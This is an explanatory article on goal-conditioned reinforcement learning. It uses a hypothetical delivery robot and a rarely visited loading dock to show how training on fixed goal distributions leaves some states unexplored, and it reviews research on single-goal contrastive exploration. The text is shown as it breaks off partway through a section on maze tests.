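# Fixed Goal Distributions, State Coverage and Rare Failures in Reinforcement Learning

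## What is a goal distribution, and what counts as a rare failure state?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts on its environment and receives a numerical reward that depends on the result. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a goal, such as a place to reach, and must use a single set of learned behaviours for many goals. Designers often draw these goals from one fixed distribution of typical tasks. During training, the agent then mostly visits states on the way to typical goals. It may do very well in those states but still fail in one it almost never encountered. Because such states are rare, these failures hardly change its average success rate.

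In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot works in a building of 100 cells and can move north, south, east or west at each step. Its routes to its typical goals use 60 cells. The other 40 form a loading dock, which the robot can enter only by three specific moves in a row, all of them off its usual routes. In deployment, a blocked corridor sends it into the dock in 1 episode out of 10,000. The dock has a way out, so a competent robot could still complete the delivery from there.

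### States, episodes and the training objective

A *state* is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what happens next. For the robot, this is mainly the cell it stands in, plus how many of the three entry moves it has just made. An *action* is one of the four moves, and a *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. An *episode* begins in a starting state and lasts until the robot reaches its goal or runs out of time. The *return* is the sum of the rewards collected during the episode. Most algorithms multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

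The idea of training one agent for changing goals is old: Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm for it. The modern version feeds the goal to the network together with the state, which makes the policy *goal-conditioned*. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state the objective in a clean form. They treat a goal as a set of states. The agent earns 1 on entering the set, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, so its expected return equals its probability of success within a time limit of T steps. Averaging over starting states as well as goals gives

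J(π) = Σ p(g) · μ(s) · P(policy π reaches g from s within T steps)

where the sum runs over all goals g and starting states s, p(g) is the probability with which the designer draws goal g, and μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same double average, with discounted rewards in place of the success probability.

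A state affects J only if episodes start there or pass through it on the way to a goal that the designer draws. Suppose two policies make identical, perfect deliveries along the 60 cells, but in the dock one drives straight out and the other goes round in circles. Both have the same J. Florensa and colleagues reasonably call their average success over goals "coverage", since it measures how much of the goal set the policy can reach, but it does not measure which cells the robot can cope with on the way.

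An average over every state can still hide where an agent fails. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents on an open 8-by-8 grid with four moves and tested each one from every start to every goal, for a total of 4,032 pairs. In the main setting, mean success was 0.44, and individual runs ranged from 0.26 to 0.67. At test time, a policy always made the same move in the same cell for a given goal, so every path had to end at the goal, at a cell where the agent stayed put, or in a loop. Dash could therefore list which starting cells led into each trap. If none of the cells next to a goal leads into it, every start fails. For some goals, a neighboring cell did lead in, but distant starts still failed because the agent got stuck in a trap elsewhere first. These failures are far too common to count as rare, but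 a robot that fails in the loading dock could fail in the same way, by moving back and forth between two cells until time runs out.

### Desired, behavioural and achieved goals

"The training goals" can mean several things. *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, Chan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three distributions. The *desired goal distribution* gives the probability that each of the designer's goals arises, and it is "fixed" if these probabilities do not change during training. The *behavioural goal distribution* gives the probability of each goal that the agent pursues while it collects data. Sigaud's lecture slides, *GCRL*, describe these as the "goals we input to the policy". The *achieved goal distribution* records how often the agent reaches each possible goal in the collected data, whether or not anyone intended it.

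Suppose people send the robot's parcels to a few offices. Those offices make up the *support* of the desired distribution, which is the set of goals with probability above zero. If the training program gives the robot the same offices in the same proportions, the behavioural distribution equals the desired one. *MapGo* (2021) notes that this is usual when there is no added mechanism for selecting goals. The achieved distribution is broader because Pitis and colleagues count the goal that each visited state satisfies, not just the final state's. If any cell can be a goal, every corridor cell the robot crosses is therefore an achieved goal. The support of the achieved distribution can grow to all 60 route cells, but it includes the dock only if the robot strays there.

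A designer can change the behavioural distribution while keeping the desired one fixed. Florensa and colleagues do this by training on goals that the current policy reaches between 10% and 90% of the time.

The *start-state distribution*, which determines where an episode begins, is separate from all of these. Some formalisms, such as the one in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025), define it independently of the goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) allows the more general case in which a joint distribution produces the start and goal together, and the goal stays fixed for the whole episode. In one of the paper's robot-arm tasks, changing either distribution made learning possible. The arm had to pick up a box and bring it to a target in the air, and at first no policy learned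 the task until the researchers began half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air.

### Hindsight relabelling in one episode

An unskilled agent has almost nothing to learn from if it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. *Hindsight relabelling*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced as Hindsight Experience Replay, reuses a failed episode as if the goal had been a state the agent actually reached.

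Suppose the robot starts in cell A and must reach office G in four moves. It goes east, east, north and east, and ends in cell E. Under the reward rule of Andrychowicz and colleagues, a move earns 0 if it lands on the goal and −1 otherwise. The algorithm stores the four moves twice, once with G as the goal and once with E as the goal.

| Move | Reward if the goal is G | Reward if the goal is E |
|---|---|---|
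| A to B, east | −1 | −1 |
| B to C, east | −1 | −1 |
| C to D, north | −1 | −1 |
| D to E, east | −1 | 0 |

The right-hand column contains a success, from which the network can learn that going east from D reaches E and, over repeated updates, that the earlier moves lead there too. A common variant also substitutes cells from the middle of the episode as goals, so the first three moves become a successful trip to D. The substitution is valid because the goal affects which moves the robot chooses but not where each move takes it. It requires an "off-policy" learning algorithm, which can learn from actions another policy chose.

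The gain from relabelling can be large. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested it on a problem where the state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent must turn a random string into a random target. A standard algorithm, the deep Q-network, solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and easily solved strings of up to 50 bits with it.

Relabelling changes the goals attached to stored data but leaves the episode itself unchanged. In the terms above, the robot in the example had one behavioural goal, G, throughout. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) uses the term differently, and lists relabelling among the reasons why a behavioural goal may differ from the desired one. As Pitis and colleagues point out, an agent with relabelling must still encounter a goal, or something sufficiently similar, to learn about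 it. The algorithm can turn any of the 60 route cells into a practice goal, but not a dock cell that appears in no stored episode.

### Occupancy and the three-way division of states

How much time a policy spends in each state is its *occupancy*. Theoretical work often uses a discounted version,

d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains as "the discounted share of visits" to s. The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. Discounting tilts them towards the start of the episode, though often only slightly: in the survey's example of an owner who decides when to replace an engine, the state in which the process starts has a discounted share of 0.690 and an undiscounted long-run share of 0.667.

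Occupancy is the share of time spent in a state, so it differs from the share of episodes in which the state occurs. The robot is diverted to the dock in 1 of every 10,000 episodes. If all episodes last equally long and a diverted robot spends half of its episode in the dock, the 40 dock cells together have a deployment occupancy of 1 in 20,000. A robot that never finds the way out spends longer there, which raises the occupancy.

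Low occupancy alone does not reveal whether the agent could have visited a state at all. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose own experiments used the video game Amidar, divide states by how an agent can come to meet them in its training environment:

- *On-policy* states are those that the agent meets with a probability above some small threshold α when it follows its own trained policy from the training starts.
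- *Reachable but off-policy* states are those that some other policy would meet with a probability above α, while the agent's own policy does not.
- *Unreachable* states are valid states that no policy meets with a probability above α from those starts.

They illustrate the division with a grid in which every move takes the agent one column to the right. From a fixed start, the agent can never reach the corners to its left. However, someone could place it in one of those corners, and it could reach the goal from there. A configuration that the environment's rules do not cover, such as a screen of random pixels, is not a state in this scheme.

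With typical goals and starts, the robot's 60 route cells are on-policy. The dock is reachable but off-policy, since a policy that deliberately made the three entry moves would get in every time. A sealed storeroom, a 101st cell that no sequence of moves leads to, would be unreachable. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, use a weaker definition, under which a state is reachable if some policy has any non-zero chance of meeting it during training. The dock is reachable under both definitions.

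"Off-policy" describes a state here, whereas in the account of relabelling above it describes a learning algorithm, a largely unrelated use. Whether a state is off-policy depends on the finished policy, so a state visited during training can still be off-policy. The robot may have run into the dock many times in its first hours of training, before it learned efficient routes, and Witty and colleagues warn that an evaluator without access to the training episodes cannot know whether it did.

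### Rare failure states and other unusual situations

A *rare failure state* is a state that the agent seldom meets and from which the trained policy fails although a better policy would succeed. The last condition excludes failures that training did not cause, such as a robot failing to make a delivery because its battery is dead. Witty and colleagues apply the same idea when they measure performance by comparing the value the agent obtains from a state with the value the best possible policy would obtain from it. They also check whether the agent's own estimate of that value is accurate.

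How rare a state is depends on the distribution of situations. The dock is rare in deployment in our example, but if the corridor closed for a month of repairs, the same cells could come up every day. *Failure probability*, the chance that an episode fails when situations come from a stated distribution, also depends on that distribution. If the robot fails from every dock cell, the dock adds at most 0.0001 to the robot's failure probability in normal deployment, but the failure probability for episodes that start in the dock is 1.

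The dock can become relevant in several ways, which call for different abilities. The goal is unusual if a clerk addresses a parcel to a dock cell, because the robot then has to find its way in from a familiar place. The start is unusual if night staff leave the robot charging in the dock and switch it on there in the morning to make an ordinary delivery. The start and goal might also both be ordinary, but the robot ends up in the dock partway through the trip, which is an unusual state met midway. A change in the environment can also demand new behaviour, even in familiar cells, as when builders lay a polished floor on which every move carries the robot two cells. Witty and colleagues class a change in the rules of movement as a problem of transfer, separate from that of coping with new states. The blocked corridor starts out as a change of this sort, because one move has stopped working.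 But the example assumes that everything inside the dock behaves as it did in training, so the remaining problem is an unusual state met midway.

Weltevrede and colleagues show that some of these categories are mathematically equivalent. They use the word *context* for whatever the environment fixes at the beginning of an episode, which can include the start, the goal and the layout of the building. Provided that the agent observes everything relevant, a new context is just a new starting state. For the robot, this means treating the cell and the goal as a single input. With 100 cells, each a possible goal, there are 10,000 such pairs, and deliveries along the usual routes can produce at most 60 × 60 = 3,600 of them. Those 3,600 don't include a robot stranded in the dock with a parcel for an office, where only the cell is unfamiliar, or one starting in the usual corridor with a parcel for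 the dock, where only the goal is unfamiliar.

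## Why does training on typical goals leave some states unvisited?

The delivery robot can enter the loading dock during training, and it may do so occasionally at first, before it has learned any routes and while it still moves more or less at random. As it gets better at deliveries, it wanders less and so stops visiting the dock.

### Better policies visit fewer states

Early in training, the robot might take 40 moves to find an office that is 10 moves away, seeing many cells on the way. Once it knows the route, it visits only 11 cells, including the start and the goal. Discounting favours direct routes, and so does a reward of −1 for every move that doesn't reach the goal. (The plain success probability J doesn't, since any route within the time limit counts the same.) The policy's occupancy therefore narrows to a few corridors, and because the robot collects its own training data, the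 data narrow too.

*Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), a study of agents that learn from stored experience in video games, reports the same drift, in which an agent spends more time in high-return regions of the game as it improves. Training the agents on data from more recent policies also improved performance on most games, but it helped much less in games with sparse rewards, such as Private Eye. Designers who want high scores therefore often have a reason to discard early exploration data.

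An agent can also lose skills it already has. In *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018), an agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it in one go, so it first had to build up momentum on one side. Swinging up clockwise or anticlockwise earned the same reward. The agent stored only its last 50 episodes. After 100 episodes of thorough exploration, it could swing the pendulum up both ways, though it preferred one. The researchers then gradually reduced the exploration, and the stored data narrowed towards the preferred swing. By episode 390 the agent had lost the other swing, because each update to the network for the preferred one also changed its output in states that no longer appeared in the data. An agent that kept all its experience, and more often replayed the parts it predicted badly, largely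 avoided the problem.

The mix of states in an agent's stored data can shift even if the agent deletes nothing. In two maze tasks, Pitis and colleagues measured the entropy of the achieved goals in an agent's stored data. Entropy is high when the goals are spread evenly. It rose while the agent chose varied goals for itself and declined once the agent trained mainly on the designer's goals, as trips to those goals came to dominate the data. Their agents never deleted anything, so the unusual places were still in the data but made up a smaller share.

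Narrowing tends to occur, but some methods avoid it. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) calls it a known failure mode of robots that train repeatedly on their own attempts, because they can keep collecting data from situations they have already mastered. In its experiments, though, the range of starting states from which the robot succeeded grew in each of three rounds, from 79.7 to 94.5 on a measure of area. That measure covers only successful starting states, so it doesn't show which states the robot encountered partway through a task.

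### Random moves rarely go far off the route

Most agents keep making some random moves throughout training. In a common scheme called *ε-greedy*, the agent makes a uniformly random move with probability ε and otherwise makes the move with the highest estimated value. If ε is 10% and the robot has four possible moves, it makes any particular wrong move with probability 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025. Entering the dock takes three particular wrong moves in a row, so each time the robot passes the entrance, it enters with probability 0.025³, or about 1.6 in 100,000.

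If the robot passes once per episode, the probability that it never enters in 10,000 episodes is

(1 − 0.025³)^10,000 ≈ 0.86.

It would need about 192,000 episodes for a 95% chance of entering even once. The result depends heavily on the number of wrong moves, k:

| Wrong moves in a row (k) | Chance per pass | Expected entries in 10,000 episodes | Chance of no entry in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
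| 1 | 1 in 40 | 250 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,600 | 6.3 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 1 in 64,000 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1 in 2.56 million | 0.004 | 0.996 |

Each extra move divides the chance by 40, so the chance shrinks exponentially in k. That factor is large partly because of narrowing. A robot that moved entirely at random would make each wrong move with probability ¼ and would enter the dock on 1 pass in 64. A hundred such passes would produce about 1.6 entries on average, ten times as many as the 10,000 later episodes. The robot therefore probably learns what it does about the dock at the very beginning, and an agent with a short memory soon discards that evidence.

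Designers usually turn off the random moves in deployment, but blocked corridors still divert the robot into the dock about 100 times per million episodes.

Theorists study an extreme version of this problem called the *combination lock*. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), each episode of the lock lasts H steps. During the first half, one correct action at each step keeps the agent in a special state, and any other action removes it for the rest of the episode. Only an agent that is still there in the second half can earn a reward. Until it first gets that far, all its value estimates stay at zero, so it can't use them to tell which action is correct. With A actions, it gets through the first half with probability at most A^(−H/2). For four actions and ten correct choices, that is about one in a million.

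The lock is hard because the agent must make several correct choices in a row. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts it with bandit problems, in which every choice is rewarded immediately. ε-greedy is slower than the best methods on bandit problems but still has a useful guarantee. In the lock, the reward it loses compared with the best policy grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

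Waiting times can also grow exponentially without a lock. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a row of n states in which two actions move the agent left and one moves it right, towards the goal. An agent that chooses actions at random needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to get from the left end to the goal, which is about 3,000 steps for n = 10 and on the order of 10¹⁵ for n = 50. A wrong move sets the agent back only one state, but the agent is twice as likely to move left as right.

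All these calculations assume that the agent leaves its route only by chance. In *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2022) proved that the number of steps needed grows only polynomially if the agent picks its own goals adaptively and can always return to the start. Some agents trained with contrastive methods have also explored widely with a single fixed goal.

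### Relabelling needs a real visit

Hindsight relabelling can't add the missing visits, because it changes only the goals in stored episodes. Of the robot's 10,000 cell-goal pairs, relabelling can't produce the 4,000 in which the robot is in the dock.

Pitis and colleagues tested what happens when exploration doesn't reach far enough. A simulated robot arm had 50 time steps to grasp a box, lift it to a target and hold it there. The researchers drew target heights uniformly from a range, which they raised from one setting to the next. The agent used hindsight relabelling and always pursued the designer's targets. To explore, it added noise to its actions and made at least 10% of them completely random. As the targets rose, this agent could no longer solve the task in a reasonable time, whereas an agent using a version of MEGA, the researchers' goal-selection method, coped with the greater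 heights.

If the box stays on the table, the relabelled goals are on the table too, so the agent can only know how to lift it by generalising. The usual version of this task avoids this problem by mixing table and air targets, as described earlier. In a harder version, every target was at least 20 centimetres up, and an agent that relied on relabelling failed. It had some success when the researchers added a method that replays unusual episodes more often, which suggests that the network could generalise to some extent. This method did not help in a maze where the agent started in one corner and every target lay in the opposite corner.

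The box-lifting experiment used only three training runs per setting, but its result fits the exponential argument well. The designer asked for high targets, so the failure showed up directly in the success rate. In the loading dock example, nobody asks the robot to deliver to the dock, so it can have a similar gap in its experience and still have an excellent success rate.

### Rare states carry little weight

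Even if the robot enters the dock once or twice, training pays little attention to what happened there. A typical algorithm adjusts the network to reduce an average error over stored moves,

L = Σ d(s, a, g) · error(s, a, g)²,

where d(s, a, g) is the share of the training data in which the robot takes action a in state s while the goal is g. A state's weight in this sum is its share of the data. Suppose the robot enters the dock once in 10,000 episodes of 50 moves and makes five moves there. Those five are 1 in 100,000 of the total. If the algorithm draws batches of 2,000 moves at random, the size that Pitis and colleagues used, a move from the dock turns up about once in every 50 batches. Replaying surprising moves more often would raise this rate, but it can't help if the robot never got in.

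Algorithms that adjust the policy directly have the same weighting. Kakade and Langford write the gradient, which gives the direction of the adjustment, as

∇J = Σ d(s) · ∇π(a; s) · Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over states and actions, d(s) is the discounted occupancy of state s, π(a; s) is the probability of choosing action a there, and Q(s, a) is the return to expect afterwards. If d(s) is zero, the state contributes nothing, however badly the policy acts in it. The average score, they conclude, is "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states".

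An agent's visits to different states can become more uneven as it learns, as an example with only two states shows. At first, the agent spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. As it learns to stay in the first state, it visits the second less often, which slows its learning there. The second state's share of the agent's time falls as low as 1 in 10 million, and the score stays almost flat for a very long time even though a better policy exists.

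An evaluation based on average success is no more sensitive, since failures at the dock can lower the robot's success rate in deployment by at most 0.01 percentage points. A test of 1,000 episodes under deployment conditions has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of including no visit to the dock. If the robot otherwise completes 95% of its deliveries, the measured rate varies by chance between tests with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, some 70 times the largest effect the dock could have. In a test building where no corridor is ever blocked, a robot that makes no random moves won't enter the dock however long the test runs.

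### The data can't settle what to do in the dock

Two hypothetical buildings are identical except for their docks. In building N, a robot that has just entered the dock gets out by going north and falls off the loading ramp if it goes south. In building S, the directions are reversed. The same robot trains in each building with the same learning algorithm.

As long as the robot stays out of the dock, its first episode starts the same way in both buildings, each move has the same result, and each update changes the network in the same way, so the next episode starts from the same policy. Any training record without a visit to the dock is therefore equally likely in N and in S, and the algorithm can't use it to determine which building the robot is in.

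Let q be the probability that, after such a record, the trained robot goes north on entering the dock, and suppose for simplicity that it otherwise goes south. It then fails with probability 1 − q in building N and q in building S, so one of these probabilities is at least ½, whatever the algorithm. Since training leaves the dock unvisited with probability 0.86, the chance of failure on entering the dock, averaged over training runs, is at least 0.43 in one of the two buildings.

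What the robot does in the dock depends on how its network extends what it learned elsewhere and on the values it started with. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) includes a proof for a learning rule that uses values for actions the agent has never tried, so the rule's behaviour depends on their default values. To avoid favouring optimistic or pessimistic defaults, the proof assumes that the data begin with one example of every action in every state. A robot trained only on typical deliveries gets no such examples from the dock.

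*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for data collected by a single policy fixed in advance. With A actions, S states and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes any algorithm needs to reliably find a near-optimal policy grows, in the worst case, at least as fast as A^min(S − 1, H). This holds even if the policy that collects the data is already close to optimal. Uniformly random moves are the best choice for that policy. With any other choice, A in the bound is replaced by one divided by the probability of the least likely action. For the robot, that is 40 instead of 4, the same factor by which each extra wrong move reduced its chance of entry. The theorem doesn't apply directly to an agent whose policy keeps changing, but the robot's policy changes very little once it has settled on its routes.

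### Could the neglect be harmless?

If the robot almost never meets the dock, it might be right to ignore it. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Explore-Go* for an agent that trains and operates in the same environment. Once the agent has found the best policy, learning to act well in states that policy never visits is "a wasted effort" and may use up some of the network's capacity.

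Training on a wider range of states can also reduce performance, as de Bruin and colleagues found when they trained an agent to position a steel ball with four electromagnets. In this task, the effect of each action changes sharply with the ball's position. Replacing some of the stored states with random ones made learning much more stable on the pendulum task, but it significantly reduced performance on the magnet task. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that fitting all the extra states makes the network less accurate in the states the policy actually visits. A larger network didn't solve the problem.

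But the argument for ignoring the dock depends on the training objective matching what the designer cares about. In the example it doesn't, because corridors become blocked only in deployment. The severity of failures matters too. Suppose that in a million deliveries the robot fails 10,000 times for ordinary reasons and 100 times in the dock. If each ordinary failure means a late parcel, and each fall from the ramp is as bad as 100 late parcels, the dock failures do as much damage as all the others combined. The argument also assumes that the agent has already found the best policy. In the combination lock and in Kakade and Langford's two-state example, a better policy would visit the neglected states, so neglecting them lowers even the average score.

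An agent can become competent in the dock without getting worse at ordinary deliveries because, as Kakade and Langford note, some policy is optimal from every state at once. Any trade-off comes from the limits of the network and the training, as may have happened with the magnets. Those limits should hardly matter in a building of 100 cells.

Generalisation is a better reason for optimism. Neural networks don't store a separate answer for every state, and a dock cell may look much like a corridor cell. The argument about the two buildings shows that no algorithm can be right in both, but most real buildings have regularities, and a network that learns them could well drive the robot out of the dock on its first visit. This depends on which regularity it learns. If every office on the robot's list lies to the east, "go east" and "take the shortest open path to the goal" could fit its deliveries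 equally well, but only the second would get it out of a dock whose exit faces west.

Training scores may not show how well an agent acts across the states it can reach. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) found that, among agents trained from the same 40 starting states, those that explored for longer acted optimally in more of the reachable states, though their training scores were almost the same as the others'. An agent can also lose what it has learned. In the pendulum experiment, the network could exploit the symmetry between the two swings, but because it used the same parameters for both, later practice at one erased what it had learned about the other.

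## Can training on a single fixed goal still explore widely?

In *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) trained an agent to pursue the same hard goal in every episode. It received no reward, yet it learned to reach goals that random movement never reached. This is surprising because, if the training goals determine which states an agent visits, an agent with only one goal should visit the fewest. The researchers had expected the agent to fail, since an agent has no sound basis for judging which actions lead to a goal until it first reaches it, and nothing in their method explicitly rewards exploration.

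### Contrastive reinforcement learning, step by step

The agent used *contrastive reinforcement learning*, a method from *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The policy, or *actor*, learns from a second network, the *critic*, which scores how well an action serves a goal. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode while pursuing the hard goal, and the algorithm stores the episode.
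2. The algorithm picks a stored state s and the action a that the agent took there. It then picks a state f that the agent reached Δ moves later in the same episode. Δ is random, and each extra move multiplies its probability by the discount factor γ. With the value Liu and colleagues used, 0.99, Δ would average 100 moves if episodes never ended.
3. The critic learns to tell this real future state from decoys, which are future states that belong to other stored moves.
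4. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly.

The critic turns the state and action into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a), and the future state into another such list, ψ(f). Its score is their *inner product*, φ(s, a)·ψ(f), which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Training raises

log [ exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(f)) / Σ exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(f′)) ],

where the sum runs over the real future state and all the decoys. (A small penalty also keeps the scores from drifting.) A fully trained critic satisfies

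φ(s, a)·ψ(f) = log Q(s, a, f) − log ρ(f).

Here Q(s, a, f) is the discounted probability that the agent is in f after taking action a in s, and ρ(f) is the overall frequency of f among future states. Suppose office G makes up 2% of all the delivery robot's future states, 8% of those that follow a move east from some cell, and 1% of those that follow a move west from it. East then scores log(8/2) ≈ 1.4 and west scores log(1/2) ≈ −0.7. Since ρ is the same for both moves, the move with the higher score is more likely to lead to G.

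The actor maximises the average of

φ(s, a)·ψ(f) + α·H,

where H is the entropy of its choice of action and α is a weight that the algorithm adjusts. The term α·H keeps the actor's behaviour somewhat random. The goals f in this average are future states from the stored data, so the agent collects data with one goal but practises reaching many. Its desired and behavioural goal distributions each contain a single goal, while its updates use achieved goals, much as in hindsight relabelling. The critic learns about many goals too: *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes the comparison with decoys as an efficient way to update on many goals at once.

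### One hard goal against a graded set

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, with five training runs on each. In three, a robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin or push a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point had to travel through a spiral maze. The researchers first checked how hard the goals were by running a policy that moved uniformly at random.

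| Task | Successes of the random policy | Episodes before the agent's first success (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 3,197 |
| Block into bin | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 9,329 |
| Spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 episodes | 11,724 |
| Peg into hole | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 15,895 |

Random movement never succeeded in 600,000 episodes, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate below about 1 in 200,000. Even at that rate, it would need 200,000 episodes on average to succeed once, more than 12 times as many as the agent needed for the peg.

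Designers normally help such an agent by adding easier goals. One experiment compared the single-goal agent with one that drew its goals uniformly from a set that people had graded from easy to hard. Both agents used contrastive reinforcement learning and were tested on the hard goal. The single-goal agent had a considerably higher success rate in all four tasks.

The arm learned simple skills before complex ones. It first learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up and place it. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. Different training runs produced different solutions. In the bin task, one run pushed the block against the wall and flicked it across, while another picked it up and dropped it gently.

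Liu and colleagues measured exploration by dividing the horizontal plane into small cells and counting how many the object had occupied since training began. The count rose steadily at first and levelled off as the agent began to succeed reliably. It leaves out the object's height and the position of the arm. They reported it only for the single-goal agent, so the experiment does not show whether that agent visited more states than the one with graded goals.

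### What happens when the object moves

Liu and colleagues tested the lid and peg agents in slightly unfamiliar situations by randomly shifting the object by up to 0.05 metres along each of three axes. They shifted it either at the start of an episode or partway through, after 20 moves in the lid task and 50 in the peg task. The single-goal agent coped well with shifts at the start and somewhat less well with later ones. It outperformed the agent with graded goals in three of the four combinations of task and timing. It could also recover from its own mistakes, as when it dropped the peg and grasped it again.

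The researchers suggest that better exploration made the agent more robust. But the agent was also more successful when nobody moved the object, so its robustness may instead be due to greater skill at the task. Moving the object a few centimetres is also a mild test, because the agent may have seen many similar positions in training, whereas it may never have visited a rare failure state.

The agent also kept some ability to reach the easier goals in the graded set, particularly in the lid and peg tasks, although it had never pursued them while collecting data. Liu and colleagues describe these goals as lying on the path from the start to the hard goal. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be stopping at a cell on the way to an office, which would be little evidence of whether it can get out of the loading dock.

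### The algorithm and the difficulty of the goal both matter

Other algorithms did badly with the same single goal. Liu and colleagues tried soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, with a reward for success, with that reward plus hindsight relabelling, and with a continuous reward designed to guide the agent through the task. They also tried RIS, which imagines subgoals halfway to the goal. Except for RIS in the maze, these methods rarely reached the goal. The agent with relabelling also practised on goals it had reached by accident, so practising on many achieved goals is not enough to produce this kind of exploration.

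Training the actor on other goals as well still seems to help. In the bin task, success fell when the actor was trained only on the hard goal and data collection stayed the same.

The form of the critic also mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced the two lists of numbers and their inner product with a single network that took the state, action and goal together, the single-goal agent did worse than the agent with graded goals in the lid and bin tasks. In this comparison, both agents trained on batches of 32 examples instead of 256 because the single network needed more memory.

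The single-goal agent lost its advantage when the goal was easy. With the goal near the start of the spiral maze, it learned at a similar rate to the agent with several goals, and both soon reached the goal every time. An agent keeps searching when its goal is far beyond its current ability, but it can reach a nearby goal before it has seen much of the maze.

An agent with an impossible goal can still fail to explore widely, even though it never has a reason to stop. In one maze, such an agent appeared to head towards its goal, got stuck and left a fair number of states unexplored.

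### Why unexplored states attract the agent

Liu and colleagues could not explain why the method explored so well. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation based on how closely the critic's representation of a state resembles that of the goal. This *goal similarity* is ψ(s)·ψ(g), where s is the state and g is the goal. At first the representations of all states are nearly alike, so every state resembles the goal. The actor heads for states with high similarity, and the critic lowers the similarity of states on paths that fail to reach the goal, so the agent then tries somewhere else.

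Their first theorem concerns the actor. It assumes that the representation of a state and action equals the average representation of the future states that follow:

φ(s, a) = E[ψ(f)].

Taking the inner product with ψ(g) and writing out the discounted average over future states gives

φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · E[ψ(sₜ)·ψ(g)], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where sₜ is the state t steps later. The right-hand side is a discounted sum of rewards, up to the constant 1 − γ, in which the reward for each state is its similarity to the goal. Apart from the entropy term, the actor therefore behaves as if it received this reward at every step, even though the environment provides none. Bastankhah and colleagues justify the assumption in two idealised cases. In one, the stored paths never overlap. In the other, the representations spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and the two sides of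 the assumption are then proportional instead of equal, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

The second theorem describes the critic before the agent has found the goal. Its assumptions are more demanding:

- The stored data do not contain the goal, and its representation ψ(g) stays fixed.
- All representations have length 1 and many dimensions.
- Each begins as the same multiple of ψ(g) plus independent random noise.
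- Training uses large batches and small steps.

With high probability, the representations of all the stored states then settle at right angles to ψ(g), so their goal similarity falls to zero.

This happens because a component that all the representations share can't help the critic tell one state from another. Suppose two representations of length 1 each have a component of 0.8 in the direction of the goal. The rest of each has length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Even if those remaining parts point in opposite directions, the inner product of the two representations is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Without the shared component, it could be as low as −1. Training pushes the representations of unrelated states apart, so it gradually removes the shared component, and the states stop resembling the goal.

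Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes a real future state for every earlier state on that path. Training then pulls the representations of those states towards ψ(g), which leaves a trail that the agent can follow again. Bastankhah and colleagues observed this trail in experiments but did not prove that it must form.

The theorems describe the original agent only approximately, partly because Liu and colleagues did not fix the length of their representations. The second theorem also describes where training ends up for a fixed set of data, while a real agent keeps adding states as it explores. Bastankhah and colleagues acknowledge that adding states breaks the symmetry their proof relies on, and they give no guarantee about how many episodes the agent needs.

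### Tests in small mazes and puzzles

To find out whether neural networks were responsible, Bastankhah and colleagues built a version without them. It stored a separate list of 16 numbers for each state, and the researchers gave it information in advance about where each action led. They tested it in a maze of four rooms and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three positions without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

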